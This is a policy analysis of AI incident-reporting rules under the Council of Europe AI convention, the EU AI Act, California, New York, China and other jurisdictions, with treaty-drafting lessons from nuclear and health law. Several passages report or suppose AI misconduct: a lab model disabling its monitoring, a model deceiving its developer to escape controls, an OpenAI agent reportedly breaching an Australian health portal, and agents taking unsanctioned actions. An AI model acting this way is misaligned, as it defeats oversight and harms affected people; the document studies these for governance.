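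Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is also outside the convention, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption covers much of what worries AI safety specialists. It would probably apply to a model that disables its own monitoring inside a laboratory, since nobody outside is affected, but probably not to a test in which agents escaped onto the internet and reached people's medical records. Each party has to decide which tests qualify, since the convention does not list them. Civil society groups had asked for duties that covered early research too, but government officials resisted because they feared stifling innovation.

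### EU law and territory

Article 27(2) is a disconnection clause, under which parties that belong to the EU apply EU rules in their dealings with one another and the convention in full in their dealings with everyone else. It also covers non-members as far as EU rules bind them, which matters for countries that take part in the EU's internal market. At present no EU member state has signed in its own name, because the EU signed on behalf of all 27. But the clause would allow news of an accident at a French developer to reach Madrid under the AI Act's reporting rules, while Tokyo would depend on the convention's looser duty to share information.

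Article 32 lets a party specify the territories to which the convention applies. Ukraine has excluded the areas under Russian occupation until it regains full control of them, which is reasonable because it cannot enforce the convention there. The EU has listed the territories where its own treaties apply. According to the explanatory report, a party that left out part of its territory without a valid reason, such as a separate legal system, would defeat the convention's object and purpose. But island territories fairly often have separate legal systems, so a party could have a valid reason to exclude an island where a company could put a data centre.

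### What the convention offers on incidents and audits

Article 25 comes closest to incident reporting. Parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, positively or negatively. The duty expressly includes risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector, and it applies despite the research exemption. It could therefore cover a laboratory model that disables its monitoring, even though most of the convention would not.

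The convention provides a weak warning system. It does not define an incident, set a deadline, prescribe a form or require a contact point. The words "as appropriate" let the sender decide when to share information and much of what to include, and a yearly exchange of papers would arguably be enough. The trigger also does not fit well with the events that governments worry about most. An attack by an AI agent that closes a hospital affects human rights, and an intrusion into a patient database affects privacy, but the theft of a powerful model from its developer might affect neither until somebody used it.

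Article 16 is more detailed on domestic measures. Parties must have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems, including monitoring for harm, documentation of risks and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. A government that took this seriously would end up with most of the records an auditor needs. The explanatory report adds that documentation "may include" public reporting of adverse impacts and that testing "may include" giving independent auditors access to aspects of AI systems, but neither is a duty.

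Article 26 requires each party to have one or more bodies that oversee compliance, act independently and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. These can be existing regulators with a wider remit, and they can sit within a government department if they are sufficiently separate from those they supervise. Each body oversees compliance only in its own country. The convention would not entitle a British overseer to examine a Canadian developer's model, or to see its Canadian counterpart's findings beyond what Canada shares under Article 25.

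### Reports, disputes and amendments

Once the convention is in force, each party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private actors. Ukraine would have to describe the measures that its declaration leaves open. The Conference decides the format of the reports, so it could require the common form that States A, B and C lacked.

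The Conference is also responsible for identifying problems, including the effects of any reservation or declaration. The Vienna rules leave that work to each state. The Conference can recommend interpretations, which are not binding but which parties should take into account in good faith. It has no fixed schedule, and the Council's Secretary General convenes it when necessary and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks. It writes its rules of procedure by consensus in the first year, which gives the earliest parties a large say in how thorough the reports will be. Hoxtell argued that requiring thorough reports would make the treaty more effective but might deter states that have yet to ratify.

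Parties that disagree about the convention must try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They may also bring it to the Conference, whose role is consultative. No party can take another to court under the convention unless both agree. The European Court of Human Rights might one day consult the convention when it applies existing human rights law, which would give people in the Council's member states an indirect remedy that people in Japan or the United States would lack.

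An amendment to the convention takes effect only if the Committee of Ministers approves it and every party then accepts it. With 21 parties, twenty acceptances would not be enough. The drafters chose this rule so that the convention would evolve "in a uniform manner", and it does prevent parties from being bound by different versions of the text. It fits oddly with Article 3, though, because a party that can block a new deadline for everyone can also loosen its own commitment on companies by writing to the Secretary General.

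The drafters meant this procedure mainly for minor and technical changes, and expected larger ones to be made in separate protocols. The preamble also allows for "further instruments to address specific issues", which could include an agreement on incidents. Only the states that joined such a protocol would be bound by it.

### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. As of 23 October 2026 it had one, from the EU, which is not a member of the Council. The EU deposited its ratification on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

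Several web pages nonetheless present the convention as already in force or about to be. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gave 1 November 2025 as the starting date and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed, and France had not signed separately. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that begins with the fifth ratification. Even if four states had ratified on the day of the Dutch record, the earliest possible date would be 1 February 2027.

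Signatures have come more easily than ratifications. Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June 2026. Fifteen signatories are Council members, five are non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and one is the EU. Three small members and one other state would be enough to bring the convention into force, so it could take effect without binding the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

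*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, gives some reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules. Some governments may also hesitate because entry into force would start the Conference, which would monitor how they implement the treaty. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a binding treaty in form that for now works mainly as a signal. States earn credit for supporting the first AI treaty and postpone the burden of complying with it. Signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but its aims are so general that this requires little of them.

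### A loophole, or the price of American participation

Early drafts applied to AI systems whether a public or a private actor ran them. The July 2023 draft dropped that rule, and Hoxtell noted that company representatives attended far fewer plenary meetings after the draft appeared. They may have concluded that the remaining questions did not concern them, which would suggest that the change was significant.

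The EU wanted the convention to cover companies by default and let states exempt themselves. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted companies left out unless a state chose to include them. American negotiators argued that they could not sign otherwise. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and existing law let the Biden administration bind federal agencies and their contractors but few others. The American model largely prevailed, though the Commission won the compulsory declaration. A party that declines to apply the chapters to companies must still address the risks they create, so Hoxtell's term for the outcome, "opt-in", slightly understates every party's obligations.

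The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had always held that a binding AI treaty should include private actors. In its opinion on the draft, adopted on 18 April 2024, it regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* described this gap as a potentially significant loophole. The Assembly also urged member states to apply the convention fully to private actors when they ratify, as DataGuidance's *CoE Parliamentary Assembly issues opinion on draft AI convention* (2024) reported. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024) made a similar appeal to signatories. A political scientist in The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* called the clause a "get-out clause for the private sector". Campaigners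 told the negotiators that most of the risks to human rights come from the way companies design and use AI, which is hard to dispute when companies build nearly all the leading models.

Defenders of the compromise argue that if the convention had covered companies by default, the United States would probably have stayed out, and American developers would be no more subject to it than they are now. Many EU governments, including Germany and France, preferred wide membership to an ambitious text with few members. They could accept a less ambitious text because the AI Act would bind their companies whatever the convention contained.

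That defence holds for the United States, but so far the concession has secured only signatures. None of the five non-European signatories has ratified the convention, and Hoxtell thought it highly unlikely that the United States would do so under the Trump administration.

The concession was also open to states that had not made it a condition of signing. Ukraine, a Council member, has already taken the lighter route against the Assembly's advice, and it is uncertain whether it would have accepted a stricter text. Eighteen signatories have yet to declare how they will treat companies. Thirteen of them are Council members that received the same advice, including the United Kingdom, which backed the American position in the negotiations.

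## Comparing the reporting rules that already exist

The Council of Europe convention lets each party decide when and how much information to share about an incident. Domestic law is already more specific. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring AI companies to report certain incidents, and China has rules on networks and online content that cover some of the same events. Drafters have a practical reason to start with these laws, since companies will keep reporting under them until someone changes them.

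### The duties side by side

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The two American state laws came later that year. In the table, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Applies in December 2026? |
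|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authority where the incident occurred, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | No | In force, but probably binds nobody until December 2027 |
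| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same four harms | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | Indirectly | Yes, for signatories |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases | In part | Yes |
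| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | In part | From 1 January 2027 |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Operators of the affected network | Cyber incidents of "relatively major" grade or worse | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator | Sector regulators, police or cyberspace authorities | No | Yes |
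| China, generative AI measures | Providers of public generative AI services | Illegal content or illegal use | No fixed period | "Relevant" authorities | No | Yes |

The EU rows share one definition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording of Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the four harms in the table, so the harm must already have happened. Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, meaning those used in ways the Act treats as dangerous to health, safety or rights, such as recruitment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the deadlines, which do not simply follow the severity of the harm. A provider has ten days to report a death but only two to report a disabled power grid,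 perhaps because an infrastructure failure is more likely to still be spreading.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the provider's duty to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what it knows about serious incidents. The article sets no deadline in days, but the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice does. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. They then report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day category goes beyond the Act, whose definition of a serious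 incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. For providers that did not sign, the only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay".

In September 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on its draft guidelines for Article 73 of the AI Act (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the draft clarifies what makes an incident serious and what each company involved must do. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the draft leaves out general-purpose models. It adds that financial firms, which already report major computer incidents under another EU law, would have to file an additional report under the AI Act only where fundamental rights are at stake,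 such as when a model rejects loan applicants on discriminatory grounds. So even within the EU, which authority learns of an incident can depend on the industry.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its "critical safety incident" is narrower than the EU's serious incident in most respects. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category is harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single event. The last category, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic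 risk.

An early draft of New York's RAISE Act set its own reporting trigger of 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues found that the final act instead adopts California's definition. The two states therefore already share a trigger, word for word, but have different deadlines.

China's reporting duties come from rules with other purposes. Measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report an incident, central government bodies two hours and most other network operators four. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that finds illegal content or illegal use to act on it and report it. Neither set of rules has a category for an AI system that acts against its developer's intentions.

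### Which duties bind anyone in December 2026

Article 73 is the difficult case because it has probably taken effect without yet binding anyone. The general body of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, a date that Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* confirms for provisions not yet applicable. In July, the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, which do not include Article 73. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and no provider can have one before the classification rules apply. A regulator might argue that systems plainly on the list already count as high-risk,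 but a provider could credibly reply that the classification rules do not yet apply.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some of these reports. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, its reports will generally go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The Office must then inform the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a developer's representative is in Dublin and an incident happens in Lisbon, this rule requires the Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Portuguese one. Under Article 73, the report would have gone to the Portuguese authority.

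Article 55 of the EU AI Act already binds providers, and California's SB 53 has done so since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless federal law overrides it first. In December 2026, a developer of the largest models that sells in both the EU and California must therefore report a broad range of incidents to the EU without a fixed deadline, and a narrower range to California within a fixed deadline.

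### Twenty other jurisdictions

A multilateral agreement would need parties well beyond these few. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen states, among them Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has enough influence to affect how companies use and sell the models. Of its 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 document a duty to report, whether imposed or recommended, and the other 78 are confirmed absences of any such duty.

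Those figures depend heavily on how the team coded them. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites, using the same list of terms for every jurisdiction. They accepted only primary texts, including guidance, strategies and unpassed bills, and left out defence, court rulings and companies' voluntary promises. An instrument was in scope if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass, or if it addressed a risk specific to such AI. The researchers made one record for each relevant section. A section counted as incident reporting only if it created a duty to notify whose trigger involved one of the harms in the OECD's definition of a serious incident, such as death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They recorded a provision as absent only after completing the search and finding nothing. Outside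 experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest.

The team assessed each of its 101 instruments separately, so a country with many AI documents can account for many of the 78 absences. The count by jurisdiction is more useful to a drafter. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, and France and Germany rely on EU law.

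Only nine of the 27 positive records place the duty to report on the company that provides the AI, and only three of those are binding and in force, all of them EU law. Six of the 27 set a definite deadline. Two Indian cybersecurity guidelines allow six hours, a Brazilian rule for the courts allows 72 hours, and the other three are European. The remaining records use words such as "promptly" or leave the deadline to a later rule.

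South Korea's 2025 framework act on AI puts binding duties on developers, but Schwab and colleagues found no channel in it for reporting incidents. The only reporting provision they found is in voluntary guidance for financial companies, which covers an AI failure at a bank but not one at a developer. A draft Korean rule that was out for consultation in the summer may fill part of the gap. Other governments also rely on channels they built for data breaches, financial crime or online safety, and those channels keep their original reporting triggers. As a result, a serious AI failure that leaks no personal data and interrupts no service may trigger no report.

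The researchers acknowledge a bias in their mapping. They built their test largely from the EU AI Act, the OECD's work and a G7 process, so the EU was always likely to score well. They also excluded duties that apply only to near misses, so the study cannot show how common those are. A separate assessment with a different method had a similar result, though. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

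### The OECD's common form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has the closest thing to a neutral text. Its 2024 definition of an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU's definition uses the same four headings but sets a higher threshold, mainly by adding "serious". The OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

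In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework that uses this definition. It has 29 criteria, including the harm, the AI system and the people affected. Only seven are compulsory, which suits countries with very different capacities, since a small regulator can file a valid report with seven answers and a large one can answer the rest.

Use of the framework is voluntary, and none of the laws in the table requires its reporting form. Its definition is more widely used. The OECD's monitor applies it to incidents found in news reports, and Schwab and colleagues used the OECD's threshold for serious incidents as their test. The European Commission intends to align with the framework, according to its draft guidance. But it has written separate templates for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so a company that had already completed an OECD form would still have to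 fill in a European one.

### One intrusion under every regime

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that the company's researchers were using to look up public spending on medicines got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and opened non-public files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said the files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*.

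Australia had no binding rule requiring the developer to report to it. The only Australian reporting provision in the mapping that applies to providers is non-binding guidance.

California would not have received a report either. The agent injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it deceived OpenAI. New York's law has the same trigger and did not yet apply. Even if the event had met the trigger, the report under either law would have gone to an American state office with no duty to tell the Australian government.

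Article 55 of the EU AI Act is not limited to incidents in Europe, and OpenAI sells its models there. But it is hard to find any of the four harms in the Australian case. The closest is a breach of fundamental-rights law, but this refers to Union law, which does not protect an Australian statistics portal. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, OpenAI might have owed the AI Office a report within five days if reading those files was a "serious" cybersecurity breach. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so its coverage of an agent running on an unreleased model is open to argument. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) considered the July intrusion at Hugging Face reportable, and OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office, but they warned that future incidents may not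 be reportable.

If the developer had been Chinese, China's cybersecurity measures would have applied to it only if its own network had been damaged. If the portal had been in China, the agency running it would have had two hours to report. India's guidelines similarly give the affected organisation six hours. Both deadlines apply to the victim, which in this case did not notice the incident.

Instead, reporting depended on the company's goodwill. OpenAI learned of the breach in August while reviewing its models' activity, and emailed a general Australian government mailbox 10 to 40 days later, on 10 September. The message reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days after that, on 15 September. A legal deadline could have shortened the first delay, and a named contact point the second. Neither would have shortened the weeks between the intrusion and its discovery, because every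 deadline in the table starts running only once somebody knows about the incident.

The European AI Office was therefore the only government body with even an arguable claim to a report. The Australian government had no claim, even though the portal was its own, and neither did the US federal government, even though the agent's developer is based in the United States. If the agent had gone on to a third country's systems, that country's government would have had no claim either.

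### What the regimes already share

The laws have more in common than the table shows. All of them require a company to report to a public authority, usually within a fixed time after it becomes aware of the event. In the EU, California and New York, a company must report a death that a frontier model causes through loss of control, and the OECD's definition covers the same event. A treaty could adopt this small area of agreement without asking any of those legislatures to widen its law.

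The contents of the reports also overlap. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) begins with the dates of the report and the incident, the time of detection and the date when the company realised it had to report. The company can mark the report as initial, follow-up or final, so it can send what it knows and complete the report later. California requires the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies and a statement of whether it involved internal use of a model. Chinese operators report the time and type of the incident, its effects and what they have done about it. Officials in all these places would be familiar with a first notice that gave the date, a description, the known effects and the measures taken.

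The regimes also share gaps. None requires the authority that receives a report to routinely warn foreign governments. None requires outside evaluators to report incidents, although Schwab and colleagues recount that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. No body in Schwab and colleagues' sample is responsible for combining reports from different developers, so the same fault in three companies' models could produce three small reports without raising an alarm, or no reports at all if each event fell below the threshold.

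### Where the conflicts are

Most of these differences still let a company comply with all the rules. A company that reports an incident within 24 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and every model above California's computing threshold is also above the EU's. In such cases, a treaty can set a minimum and let domestic law be stricter.

Existing rules conflict on whether events that cause no harm must be reported. If a model in a laboratory deceives its developers and disables its monitoring, that can be reportable in California, but it is not a serious incident under the AI Act. The Code of Practice defines near misses, but according to Schwab and colleagues, these reach the AI Office mainly through updates to a developer's safety documents, and only if the developer judges that they undermine its earlier case that the model is safe. South Korea's financial guidance treats the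 fear of an incident as enough for a report. A treaty that adopted the EU definition would leave out the events that give the earliest warning, while one that adopted California's would require the EU to amend the AI Act.

Other triggers depend on local law and cannot be identical everywhere. In the EU, a breach of fundamental rights means a breach of Union law, and the OECD's "applicable law" differs from country to country. China's duty to report illegal content is an even clearer example, since a sentence that is lawful in France may be reportable in China. Including any of these triggers in the uniform core would again give one term several meanings, each set by a different statute.

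Confidentiality is likely to cause the most practical trouble. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets in what companies report, and lets EU authorities exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The same article preserves the authorities' rights and duties to issue warnings, including across borders, so a drafter could rely on that provision for a bare warning. Sharing more detail would need a confidentiality clause that satisfies the EU and that every other party, including those with weaker secrecy laws, can honour.

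## Drafting the uniform core for incident notification

Existing AI laws have little in common beyond requiring a company to report a death that results from losing control of a frontier model. A treaty meant to give early warning needs a wider trigger for reporting. It also has to govern how governments notify each other, which those laws leave out. Treaties on nuclear accidents and disease have done this for decades, and their texts and records show where such clauses fail. Most of the clauses need only one part to be identical for every party.

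### The trigger

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Sweden detected the fallout before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Five months later, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It requires a state to give notice of an accident that meets three conditions. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor or the transport of nuclear fuel. A release of radioactive material must have occurred or be likely. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A state may therefore have to give notice before any release occurs, and even if nobody is hurt.

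The term "significance" weakens the Convention because it has no numerical threshold, so the state that had the accident judges whether its neighbours need to know. Article 3 helps a little by letting parties report other nuclear accidents voluntarily.

The border condition is harder to apply to AI incidents than to nuclear accidents. Forecasters can predict where wind will carry fallout, but an AI agent can run on a rented server without its operator knowing which country the server is in. If notification required a proven effect abroad, officials could delay it until they had proof. The nuclear wording avoids this problem by covering accidents that "may result" in a release across a border.

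The International Health Regulations combine a list of diseases with a test for other events. Countries must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS or any new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials ask whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread internationally, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO.

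A list is quick to apply and makes failures to report easy to prove, but it goes out of date. COVID-19 was not on the list when it appeared, even though its virus is closely related to the SARS virus, so officials had to rely on the test. The test requires more judgement and produces many reports of events that never become emergencies. PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, counted 4,861 events reported between 2007 and 2022 and seven declared international emergencies, or about one emergency for every 700 reports. WHO has coped with roughly 300 reports a year, which suggests that a low threshold is workable if an organisation has the staff to sort the reports.

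A third kind of trigger comes from domestic proposals. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggested that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, using evidence to argue that it does not pose, for example, an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would be a reportable incident, whether or not it caused harm. Legislators would then not need to foresee every kind of failure. This would not work as a uniform trigger, though, because each developer would in effect write its own and could reduce what it had to report by claiming less.

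### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether such triggers would catch real AI incidents. They drew on rules for health, finance, cybersecurity, nuclear safety and AI to reduce 27 candidate questions to eight criteria, which an official applies in order. The official classifies each incident as an escalation if it calls for an international response, an alert if other countries should know about it, or otherwise a discard.

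| | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Is the system within the rules' scope? | If not, discard |
| 3 | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have a dangerous model's weights leaked without confirmed containment? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop the system? | If any, escalate at once |
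| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5 | Has harm in any one category reached "severe" or "catastrophic" on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Has the harm reached two countries, or does containing it require action abroad? | If so, escalate |
| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? | If so, escalate |
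| 8 | Did a potentially severe near miss reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | If so, alert |

For the fourth criterion, "recent" means within about 30 days if the incidents share a technical cause, such as the same model. It means 60 days if they share a pattern of use, and 90 days if different models show the same behaviour, because that link takes longest to notice.

The team then applied the questions to ten incidents. Five ended in escalation: a cyber-espionage campaign in which hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code, the mass production of non-consensual sexual images with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence, and the spreading of Kremlin propaganda across the web for AI models to absorb. Two became alerts. In one, security researchers found an exposed database of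 about 1.5 million access tokens on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

The team discarded three cases. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in an alleged ricin plot in India. The Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets fell outside the scope of existing rules. Before a school shooting in Canada, OpenAI had allegedly not alerted the authorities to the attacker's violent conversations, but the team judged that AI was a missed chance of detection and not a cause.

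These numbers can't be read as a detection rate, because the team picked the ten incidents to cover different risks and set the correct answers itself. It accepts that other assessors might judge differently. Two results are also less reliable than they look. The team discarded the military case, which it rated the most serious of the ten, to respect existing exclusions, although the framework itself proposes no excluded fields. Its explanations for the Grok and psychological-harm cases conflict. In one passage it attributes the results to the severity test, applied to many small harms together, but in another it finds that neither case reached "severe" in any category and that spread across borders decided the result.

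### Four ways to miss harm

The more useful result for a drafter is the four design patterns that Gomez and colleagues blame for missed incidents.

Some incidents become reportable only after an injury is confirmed. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only once it has led to death or injury. But the developer, which knows about the theft, will rarely learn what the thieves did with the model, and a hospital that they attack has no way of knowing where their tools came from. Neither can connect the theft to the harm, so nobody reports it. The team would drop the harm requirement where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the risk and the damage.

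Other rules judge each event alone, which can miss the combined harm of many similar events. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but an assessor who rated each image separately might give each one two or three out of five for severity. EU rules on digital resilience in finance address this by requiring firms to add together incidents that share a root cause and occur within six months.

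Legal thresholds can also be impossible to test in time. The AI Act's trigger of an infringement of fundamental-rights law requires somebody to work out which obligations apply and what breaches them, which an on-call engineer is poorly placed to do during an incident. California's figures for a catastrophe are clear but leave out a wide range of less severe incidents. The EU financial rules fall in between, with thresholds such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

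The last pattern concerns harms that have no beginning or end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule that counts this as an incident would require constant notification, while a rule that excludes it would never require any. The team proposes that companies monitor these harms as banks monitor fraud, expecting a certain rate and reporting only an abnormal rise. This requires companies to measure the same thing, which they do not do at present. Anthropic, for example, publishes a rate for "disempowerment potential", which only partly overlaps with OpenAI's risk factors.

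A treaty's uniform core can correct the first two patterns by listing events that count even when they cause no harm and by treating events with a common cause as one. It can largely avoid the third by using facts that an engineer can observe. Until companies share a measure of ongoing harms, these fit better in voluntary notices than in the core, because a duty to report an "abnormal rise" would again give one phrase a different meaning in each country.

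The trigger should also not depend on intent. Gomez and colleagues rejected intent as a criterion because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and the health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. A government that had to determine whether an incident was an accident or an attack before sending a warning would often send it too late.

### The deadline

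The nuclear convention requires a party to give the first notice "forthwith" and further information "promptly", with no deadline in hours. A party may therefore have to call within minutes, which a 24-hour limit would not require, but a government that waits two days can argue that it acted as fast as the facts allowed. A breach of a deadline in hours is easy to prove, though officials may treat the limit as the time available.

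The event that starts a notification deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. Under Article 6 of the Health Regulations, in the amended text that the Council of the EU has published, a state must notify WHO within 24 hours of *assessing* the information. Another provision gives it 48 hours to assess an urgent report. A government can therefore take three days and still comply, and it can postpone the notification deadline by prolonging its assessment.

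The record under the Regulations shows that a deadline does little by itself. In 2009, outbreaks were typically detected after 13.5 days and made public after 19, so more than two thirds of the delay came before anyone had anything to notify. Across 296 outbreaks in a later period, detection became faster over time but notification became slower. Resolve to Save Lives' *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* summarises a study of 41 health events in five countries between 2018 and 2022. Officials met a seven-day target for detection in 54% of them and a one-day target for notification in 71%. The notification target covers notice to domestic authorities, and notifying WHO is a further step.

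WHO also looks for health events itself rather than relying only on governments to report them. According to PAHO, its staff scan about 60,000 pieces of information a month on average and find about 35 new events to follow. WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cluster on 31 December 2019 from a statement on a Wuhan health authority's website. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, although the Regulations require at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

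For AI, 24 hours is a reasonable common limit, starting when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the trigger applies, even if no assessment is complete. Ortega proposed the same limit for companies reporting to their own government. The company and the government each need a deadline, because otherwise a ministry could report promptly on an incident that the company disclosed late. Parties can set shorter limits in domestic law, as India and China already do for cyber incidents. The secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, should also be able to ask a party about an incident it has learned of from other sources. The form should ask for both the date of the event and the date on which the sender claims to have learned of it, because abuse of the deadline would show up as a long gap between them.

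### The first report and later ones

The nuclear convention divides the contents of a notification into two stages. The first notice covers the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The second stage has eight items, including the facility, the assumed or established cause, the weather, the protective measures taken outside the site, and how the release is likely to behave over time. A state has to provide only the data "then available" to it, but must add to them as the emergency develops. These rules remove the usual excuse for delay, which is that the facts are not yet known.

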